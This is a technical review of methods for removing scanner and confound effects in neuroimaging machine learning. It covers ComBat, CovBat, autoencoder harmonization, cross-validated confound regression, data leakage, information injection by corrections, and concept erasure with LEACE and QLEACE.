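In simulations with only 25 people per site and 48 or more measurements, CovBat sometimes left the site easier to detect than ComBat did. Chen and colleagues suggest that CovBat estimates the covariances poorly in such cases. Adjusting more components did not always help, because the correction began to fit noise. They recommend adjusting enough components to explain 90% to 95% of the variance, depending on the sample size.

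The ADNI sites were smaller still, with about eight people each and 62 measurements per person. The forest in that test predicted the scanner's manufacturer across many sites rather than the individual site. The AUC of 0.46 is therefore weak evidence that CovBat prevents individual sites from being identified when they are this small.

### Tests with other detectors

*DeepComBat*, by Hu, Lucas and colleagues (2023), repeated the Siemens test with a larger ADNI sample and more ways of detecting the scanner. It divided 663 people into just two groups, 280 scanned on Siemens machines and 383 on others. With groups this large, ComBat can estimate the shifts accurately without borrowing much information across measurements.

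After ComBat, the usual statistical tests detected no scanner differences. When Hu and colleagues compared the distribution of each thickness measurement between the two groups, the average p-value was 0.52, about what chance would produce. MANOVA detected a difference between the groups before correction, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰², but not after.

A test based on nearest neighbours did detect scanner differences after ComBat. For each person in a sample, it finds the people whose 62 measurements are most similar and checks whether the mix of scanners among these neighbours matches the mix in the whole dataset. In the uncorrected data, 50% of the neighbourhoods had a detectably different mix. ComBat reduced this to 24%, still far more than expected by chance. After CovBat it was 6.5%, which was not significantly more than expected. This is good evidence that ComBat left a multivariate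 difference that neither the single-measurement tests nor the test of means could detect.

Hu and colleagues also proposed DeepComBat, a correction based on a variational autoencoder. An encoder network compresses a person's 62 measurements into 16 numbers, and a decoder network reconstructs the measurements from those numbers and the person's scanner group, age, sex and diagnosis. DeepComBat applies ComBat to the 16 numbers and to the reconstruction errors. It then runs the decoder as if everyone had used the same scanner and adds the corrected errors to its output.

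Five types of classifier, including a random forest, all identified the scanner least well from data corrected with DeepComBat and second least well after CovBat. DeepComBat also did best on the nearest-neighbour test, with 4.5% of neighbourhoods showing a different mix of scanners from the dataset as a whole.

### Tests on people the correction had not seen

An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test in *DeepResBat*, fitting the corrections on one set of people and testing them on another. They combined ADNI with an Australian dataset and, separately, with one from Singapore. The three datasets contained 2,787 people, with volumes for 108 brain regions. For testing, they set aside 247 pairs of people from ADNI and the Australian study, matched on age, sex, diagnosis and a cognitive test score, and 277 such pairs from ADNI and the Singapore study. They used everyone else to fit the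 corrections and train the detector.

The matching matters because making the datasets indistinguishable would be undesirable if they contained different proportions of patients. Suppose that 60% of the people in one dataset and 20% in the other have dementia, and that a correction gives both datasets the same distribution of brain measurements. Any classifier using those measurements would then diagnose dementia equally often in both, so its error rates in the two datasets would add up to at least 40 percentage points, the size of the gap. An and colleagues cite a more general theorem to the same effect. Matching people largely removes this conflict, so a good correction should leave the detector close to 50% accuracy among them.

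They compared ComBat and CovBat with three methods based on autoencoders. In the first, cVAE, training discourages the encoder from keeping information about the dataset, and the decoder receives the dataset label separately. The second, coVAE, treats age, sex, diagnosis and cognitive score the same way as the dataset label. The third, DeepResBat, first estimates the effects of these characteristics with decision trees and subtracts those effects. It then applies cVAE to the residuals and adds the effects back.

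The detector was XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. It identified the right dataset this often:

| Correction | ADNI or Australia | ADNI or Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| ComBat | 69.5% | 75.2% |
| CovBat | 67.0% | 74.0% |
| cVAE | 59.5% | 60.3% |
| coVAE | 59.2% | 55.8% |
| DeepResBat | 59.4% | 60.8% |

An and colleagues found that CovBat's advantage over ComBat was statistically significant in both comparisons (p = 0.0008 and p = 0.0095) but only one to three percentage points. The autoencoders removed more of the scanner differences, but accuracy after each of them was still significantly above chance.

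CovBat may have done worse here than in the Siemens test partly because the corrections treated each dataset as a single site. ADNI's scans came from several manufacturers' machines, while all the Australian and Singapore scans came from Siemens machines. A correction can give ADNI as a whole the same means and covariances as another dataset without removing the differences among ADNI's scanners. A detector could then learn to recognise non-Siemens scans as ADNI scans.

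An and colleagues also divided the data into 21 groups by scanner model and image-processing software. XGBoost identified the right group for 55% of people before correction, 29% after ComBat, 27% after CovBat and 29% after DeepResBat. The differences between the three methods were not significant. Chance accuracy is higher than one in 21 because the groups differed in size. The Singapore study formed a single group with about a fifth of the people, so always guessing that group would be right roughly 20% of the time.

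A correction with a low detection rate can still weaken real associations with brain volume or create false ones. After cVAE, brain volumes were less strongly associated with age and disease than with no correction. coVAE had the lowest detection rate in the table, but it produced false associations. When the researchers randomly shuffled age, sex, diagnosis and cognitive score among people and repeated the correction, far more than the expected 5% of tests found a significant link between brain volume and the shuffled values. ComBat, CovBat and DeepResBat passed this check.

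DeepResBat made it harder than ComBat did to tell which dataset a scan came from, and it also strengthened the associations with age and disease. With 50 scans per dataset, the associations were about as strong as after ComBat, and DeepResBat's advantage became clear only at about 100 scans.

Results for autoencoders also depend on how researchers set them up. Hu and colleagues tested two earlier versions with settings chosen for another dataset, and about 55% of neighbourhoods had an unusual mix of scanners, more than in the uncorrected data. An and colleagues tuned their autoencoders to the data they were using.

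### Scanning sessions within one person

The same problem arises when all the data come from one person on one scanner. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) used functional MRI recordings from eight people looking at thousands of photographs. Each person attended up to 40 sessions, which were divided into shorter runs. The data include responses from about 85,000 points in the brain for each time a person saw a photograph.

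Presentations in the same run had similar response patterns, regardless of what the photographs showed. In a table of correlations between presentations, arranged in scanning order, the runs appeared as blocks. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues therefore regressed run and session out of the response at each point, fitting the regression only on the training data. The blocks became fainter but did not disappear. They illustrate this with 250 presentations from one participant's first session and do not measure how accurately a probe could still identify the run.

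Their use of ridge regression may explain part of the remainder, because it penalizes large coefficients and so subtracts less than each run's full average response. If each run has its own zero-or-one column, the regression subtracts a fraction n/(n + λ) of that average, where n is the number of training presentations in the run and λ is the penalty strength. With 60 presentations and a penalty of 20, for example, a quarter of the average would remain.

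Ordinary regression would remove the whole of each run's average response, at least in the training data, but it could still leave blocks of similar responses. If the signal drifts slowly during a run, responses to presentations close together in time will resemble each other even after the run's average is zero.

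## Why can a confound look absent in the data used to fit the correction?

After confound regression, a linear test on the cases used to fit it will not detect the confound, because the regression leaves each feature's residuals exactly uncorrelated with the confound in those cases. This would be true even if the fitted slopes were badly wrong for other cases. In new cases the slopes are slightly off, so the residuals still carry some linear information about the confound.

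In the first section's invented example, four people gave a fitted slope of −0.2 units per year of age. Suppose the true slope in the population is −0.15. The residuals of the original four people still have zero correlation with age, but the fitted line is too steep for new people, so their residuals rise by 0.05 units per year of age.

More and colleagues regressed brain size and age out of measures of resting brain activity, then used the training data to try to predict brain size from all the residuals together. The adjusted R² was negative, and they concluded that the residuals held no information about the confounds. But the ordinary R² of such a model is zero by construction, so the negative value was not evidence that the confounds were gone. Adjusting for the number of predictors lowers a zero R² to about −0.90 with 160 features and 339 people, which are roughly the sizes of their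 smaller feature set and of each training set. When they applied the fitted correction to people outside the training data, the residuals were again correlated with brain size.

### How the trace grows with the number of features

Suppose the confound and the unrelated variation in each feature both have a variance of 1. With N cases, the error in a fitted slope is typically about 1/√N. For 100 cases that is 0.1, so a feature's residual will correlate with the confound at roughly 0.1 or −0.1 in new cases.

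A probe can add up these small errors across features. Let dⱼ be the error in the slope of feature j, and suppose that the unrelated variation is independent across features. The best linear probe weights each residual by its own dⱼ. In the weighted sum, the confound has a coefficient of Σdⱼ², and everything else has a variance of Σdⱼ². With p features, Σdⱼ² is about p/N. The share of the confound's variance that the probe can explain is therefore about

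(p/N)² / [(p/N)² + p/N] = p / (N + p).

For normally distributed data, the result is the same if the features are correlated, as long as none is an exact combination of the others. The table also gives the AUC for a confound with two equally large groups:

| Features per case used in the fit | Share of confound variance explained | AUC for two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.67 |
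| 1 | 50% | 0.92 |
| 10 | 91% | above 0.99 |

These figures are upper limits, because a real probe must learn the weights from a limited number of new cases. They still show why a correction that works well for 60 brain regions may work badly for 100,000 points.

### Accuracy below chance

Snoek and colleagues found that fitting the regression on the whole dataset, so that no case is new to it, creates a different problem. They tried to predict gender from the brain scans of 122 women and 95 men, with brain size as the confound. One set of scans measured grey matter at 412,473 points, and another measured white matter at 128,340 points. Brain size correlated with gender at about 0.6 and predicted it fairly well alone, with F1 scores of 0.78 to 0.81. The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms, and chance was 0.5.

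Without correction, a linear classifier scored up to about 0.85 in ten-fold cross-validation. When Snoek and colleagues regressed brain size out of the whole dataset before dividing it into folds, the scores fell significantly below 0.5 in every white-matter analysis and some grey-matter ones. A classifier that had only lost information would score about 0.5, so something was causing these classifiers to learn the wrong pattern.

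An extreme case with invented numbers shows how this happens. Ten men and ten women each have one measurement, and the confound is identical to gender. Regression over all 20 people gives both groups an average residual of zero. If we leave out a man whose residual is 1.8, the other nine men average −0.2, while the women still average 0. A classifier that picks the group with the nearer average will label him a woman. If his residual were −1.8, the other men would average 0.2, and the classifier would still label him a woman. When each person is left out in turn, it misclassifies everyone whose residual is not exactly zero.

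A weaker confound produces a weaker version of the same effect. Features unrelated to gender still correlate slightly with it by chance. If the confound and gender correlate at r, removing the confound from the whole dataset shrinks these chance correlations by a factor of √(1 − r²), or 0.76 when r is 0.65. A feature's correlation in the whole dataset is roughly the average of its correlations in the training and test cases. When the regression pulls that average towards zero, a feature with a positive correlation in the training cases will tend to have a negative one in the test cases.

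Snoek and colleagues confirmed this explanation with simulations. They generated 500 datasets of pure noise, each with 100 cases and 200 features. Accuracy was lower in datasets where the features' correlations with the target happened to be bunched more tightly around zero (r = 0.73 between spread and accuracy). They then added a confound and regressed it out of the whole dataset. Accuracy fell as the confound's correlation with the target and the number of features increased, reaching 0% with a perfect correlation and 1,000 features. In another simulation, with 200 cases and five features, regression over the whole dataset caused no visible problem.

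To correct this, Snoek and colleagues fit the regression within each training fold and use the same slopes to correct the test fold, a method they call cross-validated confound regression. The test cases no longer influence the slopes, so their correlations are no longer forced to oppose those in the training cases. In the noise simulations, accuracy stayed at chance for every number of features and confound strength. In the real scans, the classifier scored around 0.7, significantly above chance but below the score from brain size alone.

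Todd, Nystrom and Cohen reported in 2013 that they could no longer decode which rule a person was following from brain activity once they had regressed out reaction time. Snoek and colleagues suggest that the downward bias may explain this result, because the regression was fitted on the whole dataset. A later study that controlled for reaction time in another way still found information about the rule in many brain areas.

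### Why discarding cases raises accuracy

Snoek and colleagues also studied post hoc counterbalancing, the discarding of cases described in the first section. It removed 46% of the people from the grey-matter analysis and 40% from the white-matter analysis. Many of the scores rose, although losing so many people and a strong confound should have lowered them.

As the first section noted, the reason is that the people who remained after counterbalancing were easier to classify. For example, suppose a feature is larger in men but, among people of the same gender, smaller in those with larger brains. Counterbalancing discards mainly large-brained men and small-brained women, who are the men with unusually low values of the feature and the women with unusually high ones. Removing them reduces the overlap between men and women on that feature.

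In one simulated dataset, counterbalancing raised accuracy from 59% to 80%. The classifier misclassified 20% of the retained cases and 75% of the discarded ones. Snoek and colleagues chose this dataset because it showed the largest increase among 1,000, so the bias is usually smaller. In the real scans, the classifier also did significantly better on the retained people than on the discarded ones. The higher scores may be accurate for people like those retained, but they overstate how well the classifier would do in the population.

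### Whole-data regression on another dataset

More and colleagues compared whole-data and cross-validated regression on 377 people, again predicting sex with brain size and age as confounds. They used two sets of features: the local synchrony of activity in 160 brain regions, and the 12,720 correlations between pairs of regions. Without correction, the AUCs were 0.84 and 0.87. Whole-data regression lowered accuracy almost to chance, and cross-validated regression lowered it less. The cross-validated estimates were closer to the accuracy on 54 further people from the same project, although a sample that small allows only a rough comparison.

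The opposing correlations that Snoek and colleagues identified are a better explanation for whole-data regression's worse performance than More and colleagues' suggestion that it removes the confound more aggressively. These correlations have nothing to do with how thoroughly the method removes the confound. More and colleagues cite another group that recommended whole-data regression for its more aggressive removal, but slopes fitted on 377 people differ little from slopes fitted on the 339 in a training fold, so the two methods subtract nearly the same amount.

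More and colleagues argue that the correlations with brain size in new people could not have driven their classifier, because it learned from training data without such correlations. This is nearly right if the true slopes are the same in both samples. The classifier's weights do not depend on the slope errors, so its scores will typically correlate with brain size at only about 1/√377, or 0.05. A new model trained on the corrected data from the new people could use much more of the remaining information about brain size.

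The slopes may also differ between samples. More and colleagues tried the correction on 484 people from another project, with a different scanner and a much wider age range. When they fitted one regression to both samples combined, the residuals were still significantly correlated with brain size within each sample. For example, if the true slopes are 1 and 3 in two samples of the same size and spread, the combined slope is 2. The residuals then fall with brain size in one sample and rise with it in the other, but their correlation with brain size across the combined data is zero.

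### How much the leak matters in practice

Using test cases to fit any part of a model is called data leakage. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, measured how much different leaks change the results. They predicted age, attention problems and scores on a reasoning test from brain connectivity in four datasets of children and young adults. The table shows results from one of them, with 424 to 605 people depending on the outcome. The top row gives the correlation between predicted and true values without leakage, and the other rows show how each leak changed it:

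| Leak | Age | Reasoning | Attention problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Confound regression on all data | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Feature selection on all data | +0.03 | +0.17 | +0.47 |
| Duplicates of 20% of the people | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.28 |

Across all four datasets, confound regression on the whole dataset lowered the correlation by at most 0.09, and fitting ComBat the same way changed it by at most 0.01. Leaky feature selection raised it by up to 0.52, enough to make an outcome the model could not predict look moderately predictable.

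The confounds in this study were head motion, sex and age, except that age was left out when it was the outcome being predicted. They were probably less closely related to the outcomes than brain size is to gender, which would explain why the drop was smaller than the one Snoek and colleagues found. Rosenblatt and colleagues warn that leaky site correction would probably matter a lot if one site had scanned all the patients and another all the healthy people. Leaks also had less predictable effects in small samples. With 100 people from the largest dataset, leaky site correction changed the correlation for reasoning by between −0.13 and +0.06.

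### Could this explain the AUC of 0.46 after CovBat?

The random forest in the previous section detected Siemens scanners with a median AUC of 0.46 after CovBat, slightly worse than guessing. This may be because Chen and colleagues fitted CovBat on all 505 people before splitting them into training and test halves. They don't give this explanation; it is inferred from how CovBat works. Across the whole dataset, CovBat gives every site the same average score on each of the leading components. If people scanned on Siemens machines score above average in the training half, those in the test half will tend to score below it, the opposite of what the forest learned.

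Two details support the inference. The AUC was 0.48 or lower in about three quarters of the 100 random splits, so a few unlucky splits cannot explain the below-chance result. The test for differences in means between manufacturers gave a p-value of 1. If the manufacturers did not differ, any p-value between 0 and 1 would be equally likely, so a value of 1 suggests that their averages were closer together than chance would make them.

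Chen and colleagues got similar results when they fitted CovBat on a subset of the people, which is evidence that its success does not depend on having seen the test cases. This doesn't settle what caused the dip, because they say only that the results "largely hold", which could describe an AUC of 0.46 or one slightly above 0.5.

### How to split the data

To predict an outcome, an analyst needs a training set and a test set. The analyst estimates the slopes of the correction and the weights of the classifier from the training set, then uses the same slopes to correct the test set before scoring the classifier on it. In cross-validation, the analyst repeats this in every fold. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* follows this procedure and then tests its classifier on a separate group of people. Feature selection and scaling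 should also be based only on the training set. All scans of one person should go into the same set, and preferably all members of one family.

Harmonization adds two conditions. Brainder (2026), which describes software for fitting ComBat on training data and applying it to test data, notes that every site in the test set must also be in the training set. Otherwise, ComBat has no estimate of the missing site's shift to subtract. The analyst must also leave the outcome out of the characteristics that ComBat preserves, because if it were included, ComBat would need the test cases' true outcomes to correct their scans.

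Testing whether the confound is still present takes three separate sets of cases: one to fit the correction, one to train the probe, and one to score it. A linear probe trained on the cases used to fit the correction has no linear relationship to learn, because the residuals in those cases have zero correlation with the confound. It will do no better than a constant guess on the test set, however much linear information about the confound the test cases contain. A nonlinear probe trained on the same cases can still learn from differences in the residuals' spread or correlations, but it too will miss the linear information.

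With 900 people, for example, the analyst could put 300 in each set and then rotate the sets' roles. A correction fitted on 300 people has larger slope errors than one fitted on all 900, so the probe may find a trace that the final correction would mostly avoid. Repeating the test with correction sets of different sizes helps to identify the source of a trace, because a trace from slope errors shrinks as the correction set grows, while one from a curved relation or a difference in spread remains.

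## Can the correction itself add information about the confound?

Confound regression can add information about the confound because the analyst uses each case's confound value to calculate that case's residual. Someone who sees only the residuals may then be able to work out those values.

Suppose that a feature can only be 0 or 1, like the answer to a yes-or-no question, and that it averages 0.50 in group A and 0.52 in group B. Regressing out the group subtracts 0.50 from everyone in A and 0.52 from everyone in B:

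| Group | Residual if the feature is 0 | Residual if the feature is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | −0.52 | 0.48 |

Before the correction, the feature holds almost no information about the group. With equally large groups, the best rule for guessing the group from the feature is right for 51% of people. After the correction, each of the four residual values occurs in only one group, so a decision tree can identify everyone's group with cut-offs at −0.51, 0 and 0.49. However, a linear probe does no better than a constant guess, because the residuals average zero in both groups.

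The residuals correlate with the original feature at 0.9998, so a plot of one against the other would show almost no change. Even group means as close as 0.50 and 0.5001 would produce four distinct residuals, and only exactly equal means would leave two. Correcting a feature unrelated to the group will therefore reveal the group just as correcting a related one does, since the feature's group means rarely match exactly in a finite sample.

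The same thing can happen with a continuous confound if the feature takes only whole-number values. Suppose the regression subtracts 0.01 points from a questionnaire score for each year of age. Ignoring the intercept, which is the same for everyone, a score of 5 becomes 4.63 for a 37-year-old and 4.48 for a 52-year-old, so the decimals reveal the age. Rounding the corrected scores to whole numbers would hide the age again, but it would also undo most of the correction.

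Fitting the regression only on training data, as the previous section recommends, does not prevent this. The slope comes from the training cases, but correcting each test case still requires its own confound value. In the example above, the training and test cases would end up with the same four residuals.

### Using the outcome as the confound

In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) tested how often this happens by regressing the outcome itself out of the features. No researcher would do this in practice, but the outcome is the strongest possible confound. If the correction worked as intended, the outcome should be harder to predict afterwards. Because the outcome is the confound in this design, any model that predicts it from the corrected features is also a probe for the confound.

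They used ten public datasets, five with a category to predict and five with a number. They fitted each correction on training data only and treated differences in score of less than 0.05 as equivalent. Linear models did worse after the correction, as they should. Every type of nonlinear model did better on at least half of the datasets:

| Model | Datasets on which the score rose |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 8 of 10 |
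| Random forest | 7 of 10 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 7 of 10 |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 5 of 10 |

In one of the datasets, the task was to predict which bank customers would open a term deposit. A decision tree with two levels of cut-offs had an AUC of 0.75 on the original features and 0.98 on the corrected ones. The typical corrected feature correlated with its original at 0.99, but the tree trained on the corrected data used entirely different features from the first tree and relied on tiny differences in their values.

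Data on heart disease gave a similar result. Correction reduced the decision tree from 117 nodes to five and raised its AUC from 0.74 to 0.99. The smaller tree used only two features, both from electrocardiograms. These were originally coded as 0 or 1, so each had four possible values after correction.

Hamdan and colleagues reproduced this effect in simulated data. When a 0/1 feature had exactly the same average in both groups, the AUC after correction was 0.50. Swapping two of the feature's values within each fold made the averages slightly unequal and raised the AUC to 1.00. Rounding had a similar effect. They regressed a randomly generated continuous outcome out of an unrelated feature and measured R², the share of the outcome's variance that a decision tree could explain. With the unrounded feature, R² was about −1, worse than guessing the mean, both before and after the correction.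 With the rounded feature, the correction raised R² from −0.08 to 0.70.

More realistic confounds have a weaker effect. When the researchers simulated confounds with correlations of 0.2 to 0.8 with the outcome, regressing them out raised a random forest's score on five of the ten datasets for at least one confound strength. Stronger confounds generally caused larger rises.

### The shuffling test

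A score may rise after correction because the correction revealed information that the confound had masked, so a higher score does not prove that the correction added information. Suppose a disease raises a brain measurement by 1 unit, but one scanner reads 5 units higher than another. Subtracting each scanner's mean makes the disease easier to detect, which raises the score.

To tell these explanations apart, Hamdan and colleagues shuffle each feature separately across people, leave everyone's confound and outcome unchanged, and repeat the correction and the prediction. Shuffled features contain no information about the outcome, so the correction has nothing to reveal. If the model still predicts the outcome better than chance, the information must have come from the correction.

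In the bank data, the decision tree had an AUC of 0.48 on shuffled features without correction and 0.99 with it. The correction alone could therefore have produced all of the apparent improvement. With the weaker simulated confounds, predictions from the corrected shuffled features were above chance in nine of the ten datasets.

A positive result shows only that the correction injects information into shuffled features, and the correction may affect the original features differently. In the preprint of the same paper, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) acknowledged this objection and proposed a second test, which predicts the outcome from the fitted values that the regression subtracts. But with a single confound, each fitted value is a rescaled copy of the confound. When the confound is the outcome, the fitted values predict it perfectly unless the slope is exactly zero, even if no information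 reaches the residuals. The AUC of 1.0 they reported for the bank data is therefore not evidence of injection. The journal version largely drops this test.

### Distributions with different shapes

Injection can also happen with a continuous feature if its distribution has a different shape in each group. Suppose half of scanner A's measurements are close to 0 and half are close to 4, while all of scanner B's are close to 4. The best rule identifies the scanner correctly about 75% of the time, because half of scanner A's measurements look like scanner B's. The group means are 2 and 4. Subtracting them moves scanner A's measurements to about −2 and 2 and scanner B's to about 0. The groups no longer overlap, so a nonlinear probe can identify the scanner for every measurement.

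The original measurements already contained some of the information about the scanner. The correction added the rest by assigning different values to measurements that had been equal.

The shuffling test can miss this kind of injection. Hamdan and colleagues simulated a two-group confound and a feature whose distribution had two peaks in one group and one in the other. The outcome was the confound plus random noise, so the feature was related to the outcome only through the confound. The correction should have left nothing to predict, but it raised a decision tree's R² from 0.29 to 0.42. When they shuffled the feature, R² was 0 before the correction and −0.01 after. Shuffling had given both groups the same mixture of values, so the correction subtracted nearly the same number from everyone.

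Shuffling the feature only among people with the same confound value preserves the shape of each group's distribution. With this version of the test, R² again rose from 0.29 to 0.42. But this version is hard to apply when few people share the same values, as with continuous confounds or several confounds at once, so the researchers used ordinary shuffling elsewhere. They know of no procedure that can definitively rule out injection.

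A few extreme values can also cause injection. Suppose a feature has the same bell curve in both groups, except that 5% of group A have values near 4 and 5% of group B have values near −4. The extreme values move the group means to about 0.2 and −0.2. Subtracting these means shifts the ordinary members of the two groups 0.4 units apart, although their distributions were identical before. In a simulation of this kind by Hamdan and colleagues, the AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.58. It rose from 0.48 to 0.57 when they tested the model only on people without extreme values.

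Even randomly generated skewed features can cause injection if there are enough of them. When the researchers regressed an unrelated outcome out of 100 skewed features, a random forest could then explain 23% of the outcome's variance. With 100 normally distributed features, it explained none. The skewed features probably caused injection because they could not fall below zero. The regression subtracts a slightly different amount at each value of the outcome, so the lowest possible residual carries information about the outcome. The effect grew with the number of features.

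Collider bias is another possible cause of some of these results. A collider is a variable that both the feature and the outcome influence, and adjusting for it can create a false association between them. Hamdan and colleagues accept that this could have contributed to the results in many of their experiments. It cannot explain the result of the two-peaked simulation, because there the confound influenced the feature and the outcome, and neither influenced the confound.

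### Diagnosing ADHD from speech

Hamdan and colleagues also found signs of injection in a clinical problem. They tried to detect attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) using 6,016 measurements of speech from 126 people. Regressing out age, sex, education and a depression score raised a random forest's AUC from 0.71 to 0.86, which would make the test look much more useful to doctors.

The depression score caused most of the rise. Regressing out depression alone gave an AUC of 0.91, and doing the same with shuffled speech features gave 0.84. Depression correlated with ADHD at 0.61. If the depression scores were normally distributed with equal variance in the two groups, they would predict ADHD on their own with an AUC of about 0.86. The forest did almost as well on the shuffled features, which suggests it could recover most of the depression information useful for predicting ADHD.

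The speech measurements were continuous, so rounding could not explain the result. The researchers attribute it to features with non-normal distributions. The forest's ten most important features were completely different before and after the correction. Fitting the regression only on people without ADHD, a variant some clinical researchers use, did not solve the problem: the AUC was still 0.83 with the real features and 0.79 with shuffled ones.

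A clinic using the corrected model would have to enter each patient's depression score to correct the speech measurements. The model might then diagnose ADHD largely from depression, which is what the correction was supposed to prevent.

### A follow-up study, and a contrasting result

Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, encountered the same problem in another speech dataset. Four of them also worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication. The team used 264 measurements of speech, including rhythm and pitch, to predict 66 cognitive scores in 231 healthy adults. A random forest achieved an R² above 0.1 for only two of the scores, both completion times from the Trail Making Test, which measures attention and mental flexibility.

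Those two results agreed with earlier research, and the researchers write that they could easily have taken them as confirmation of it. But the predictions were worse when they did not regress out sex, age and education. They therefore shuffled the features 1,000 times and repeated the whole analysis each time:

| Test | R² with real features | Shuffled datasets that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
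| Trail Making Test, part A | 0.26 | 20% |
| Trail Making Test, part B | 0.21 | 1.7% |

The result for part A is weak evidence that speech predicts the score, because a fifth of the datasets with meaningless features predicted it just as well. For part B, speech probably contributes something. Kuhles and colleagues support the prediction only conditionally, since it held for at most two of 66 scores and depended on how they removed the confounds.

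In other datasets, confound regression lowers prediction scores, as researchers expect. In the brain-connectivity study described in the previous section, Rosenblatt and colleagues found that the correlation between predicted and true values generally rose when they left out the regression. In three of their datasets, it changed by 0.02 to 0.05 for attention problems, 0.01 to 0.05 for reasoning, and −0.01 to 0.06 for age. But a lower score after regression does not rule out injection, because the correction may remove more information than it adds.

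### Harmonization that uses the outcome

A correction can also inject information about the outcome. As the previous section noted, ComBat needs the test cases' true outcomes if the analyst asks it to preserve the outcome's effect. Rearranging its formula shows where they enter:

corrected y = (y − γ)/δ + (1 − 1/δ)(α + xβ).

The first term is the measurement with the site's shift removed, rescaled by the site's spread factor, δ. The second term does not depend on the measurement. If x is age and δ is 1.25, the second term adds a fifth of the value ComBat predicts from the person's true age. If δ is 1, the second term is zero, so it adds no age information.

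*Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on age prediction, using brain scans from four sites whose participants' age ranges did not overlap. The average error was 6.2 years without harmonization. It fell to 4.3 years when ComBat preserved age using the test cases' true ages, and rose to 15.9 years when ComBat did not preserve age. When every site covered a similar range of ages, the errors were all between 6.0 and 6.4 years.

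These figures do not show how much of the improvement came from the leaked ages. Ages within each site varied so little that guessing the site's average age for everyone would have given an error of only about 3.5 years, so a model could have improved just by recognising the site. Nieto and colleagues also devised a method that tries several assumed ages for each test case instead of using the true one, and its error was 4.1 years.

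### Equalising covariances one class at a time

AI researchers have found the same problem in concept erasure. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes an eraser that uses each case's true label to subtract the differences between class means. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted the label better than networks trained on the original data, which the group calls backfiring.

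Quirke and Belrose studied backfiring in more detail with QLEACE, their eraser that equalises both the means and the covariances of the classes. For a case x in class i, QLEACE calculates

Tᵢ(x) = Aᵢ(x − mᵢ) + m̄,

where mᵢ is the mean of the class and m̄ is the overall mean. The matrix Aᵢ stretches, shrinks and mixes the features so that the class's covariance matrix, Σᵢ, becomes a common matrix, Σ̄:

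Aᵢ = Σᵢ^(−1/2) (Σᵢ^(1/2) Σ̄ Σᵢ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σᵢ^(−1/2).

QLEACE chooses the common mean and covariance that require the smallest average squared change to the data. With one feature, the common standard deviation is the average across classes, and Aᵢ is that average divided by the class's own standard deviation. In the earlier example of two scanners with standard deviations of 1 and 3, QLEACE would double the residuals from the first and multiply those from the second by two thirds, so both would have a standard deviation of 2. Since both sets of residuals followed a bell curve, no information about the scanner would remain.

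Pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, so images do not follow a bell curve. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5 in two classes, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3. QLEACE multiplies distances from the average by 1.25 in the first class and by 0.83 in the second. A black pixel, which was 0 in both classes, becomes −0.125 in the first and 0.083 in the second. The means and variances now match, but the edited value of a single black pixel reveals the class. With many pixels, the edit turns the cube of possible images into a differently slanted box for each class.

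Quirke and Belrose trained several types of neural network to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, before and after erasure. They measured difficulty by the area under a curve of prediction error against the amount of training data, so a higher number means that the classes are harder to learn. LEACE equalises only the class means, and ALF-QLEACE is a version of QLEACE that does not use labels when it edits an image. In this experiment, the researchers had first scaled every pixel to the same mean and variance:

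| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward network | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 11.41 |
| LeNet, an early image network | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.08 |

QLEACE made the classes much harder to learn for the two simpler networks and much easier for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. ConvNeXt and Swin, an image transformer, at first learned more slowly from the QLEACE data than from any other version. After about 16 passes through the training images, their error fell sharply and ended below its level on unedited images. Swin's overall figure is still higher than for unedited images because it includes the slow start.

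The edit also backfired with simple networks of two or three layers on CIFARNet, another set of images, as it had with more complex networks. In both cases, the networks had learned marks left by the edit. Those marks would not help them classify an ordinary photograph, because adding the marks requires knowing the photograph's true class.

ALF-QLEACE avoids this by applying the same edit to every image. It first applies LEACE, then removes the directions in which the classes' covariances differ most, which leaves some differences in covariance behind. ConvNeXt and Swin learned more easily from images edited with ALF-QLEACE than from images edited with LEACE alone, and ConvNeXt learned slightly more easily from them than from the unedited images. ALF-QLEACE cannot have added information about the class, so a probe's score can improve just because the remaining information has become easier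 to learn. Quirke and Belrose suspected that removing the directions of highest variance helped training, but their test was inconclusive.

A correction that uses labels does not always backfire. Quirke and Belrose also used gradual optimization to adjust the images directly until the class means and covariances nearly matched. This method used the labels too, but no network learned to classify the adjusted images better than the originals.

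### When a correction cannot add information

A correction cannot add information about the confound if it applies the same fixed function to every representation and does not take the confound's value as an input. Let X be the original representation, f the function and Z = f(X) the corrected representation. Any probe that predicts the confound from Z can also be applied to X by calculating f(X) first, so the best possible probe for X is at least as good as the best possible probe for Z.

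The same argument can be made with mutual information, written I(C; X), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about C. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) represents a label-free eraser as a chain, C → X → Z, in which Z depends on the confound C only through X. Once X is known, Z provides no further information about C, so

I(C; X) = I(C; X and Z together) ≥ I(C; Z).

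This result is called the data processing inequality. It does not apply to confound regression or QLEACE, because their output depends on both X and C.

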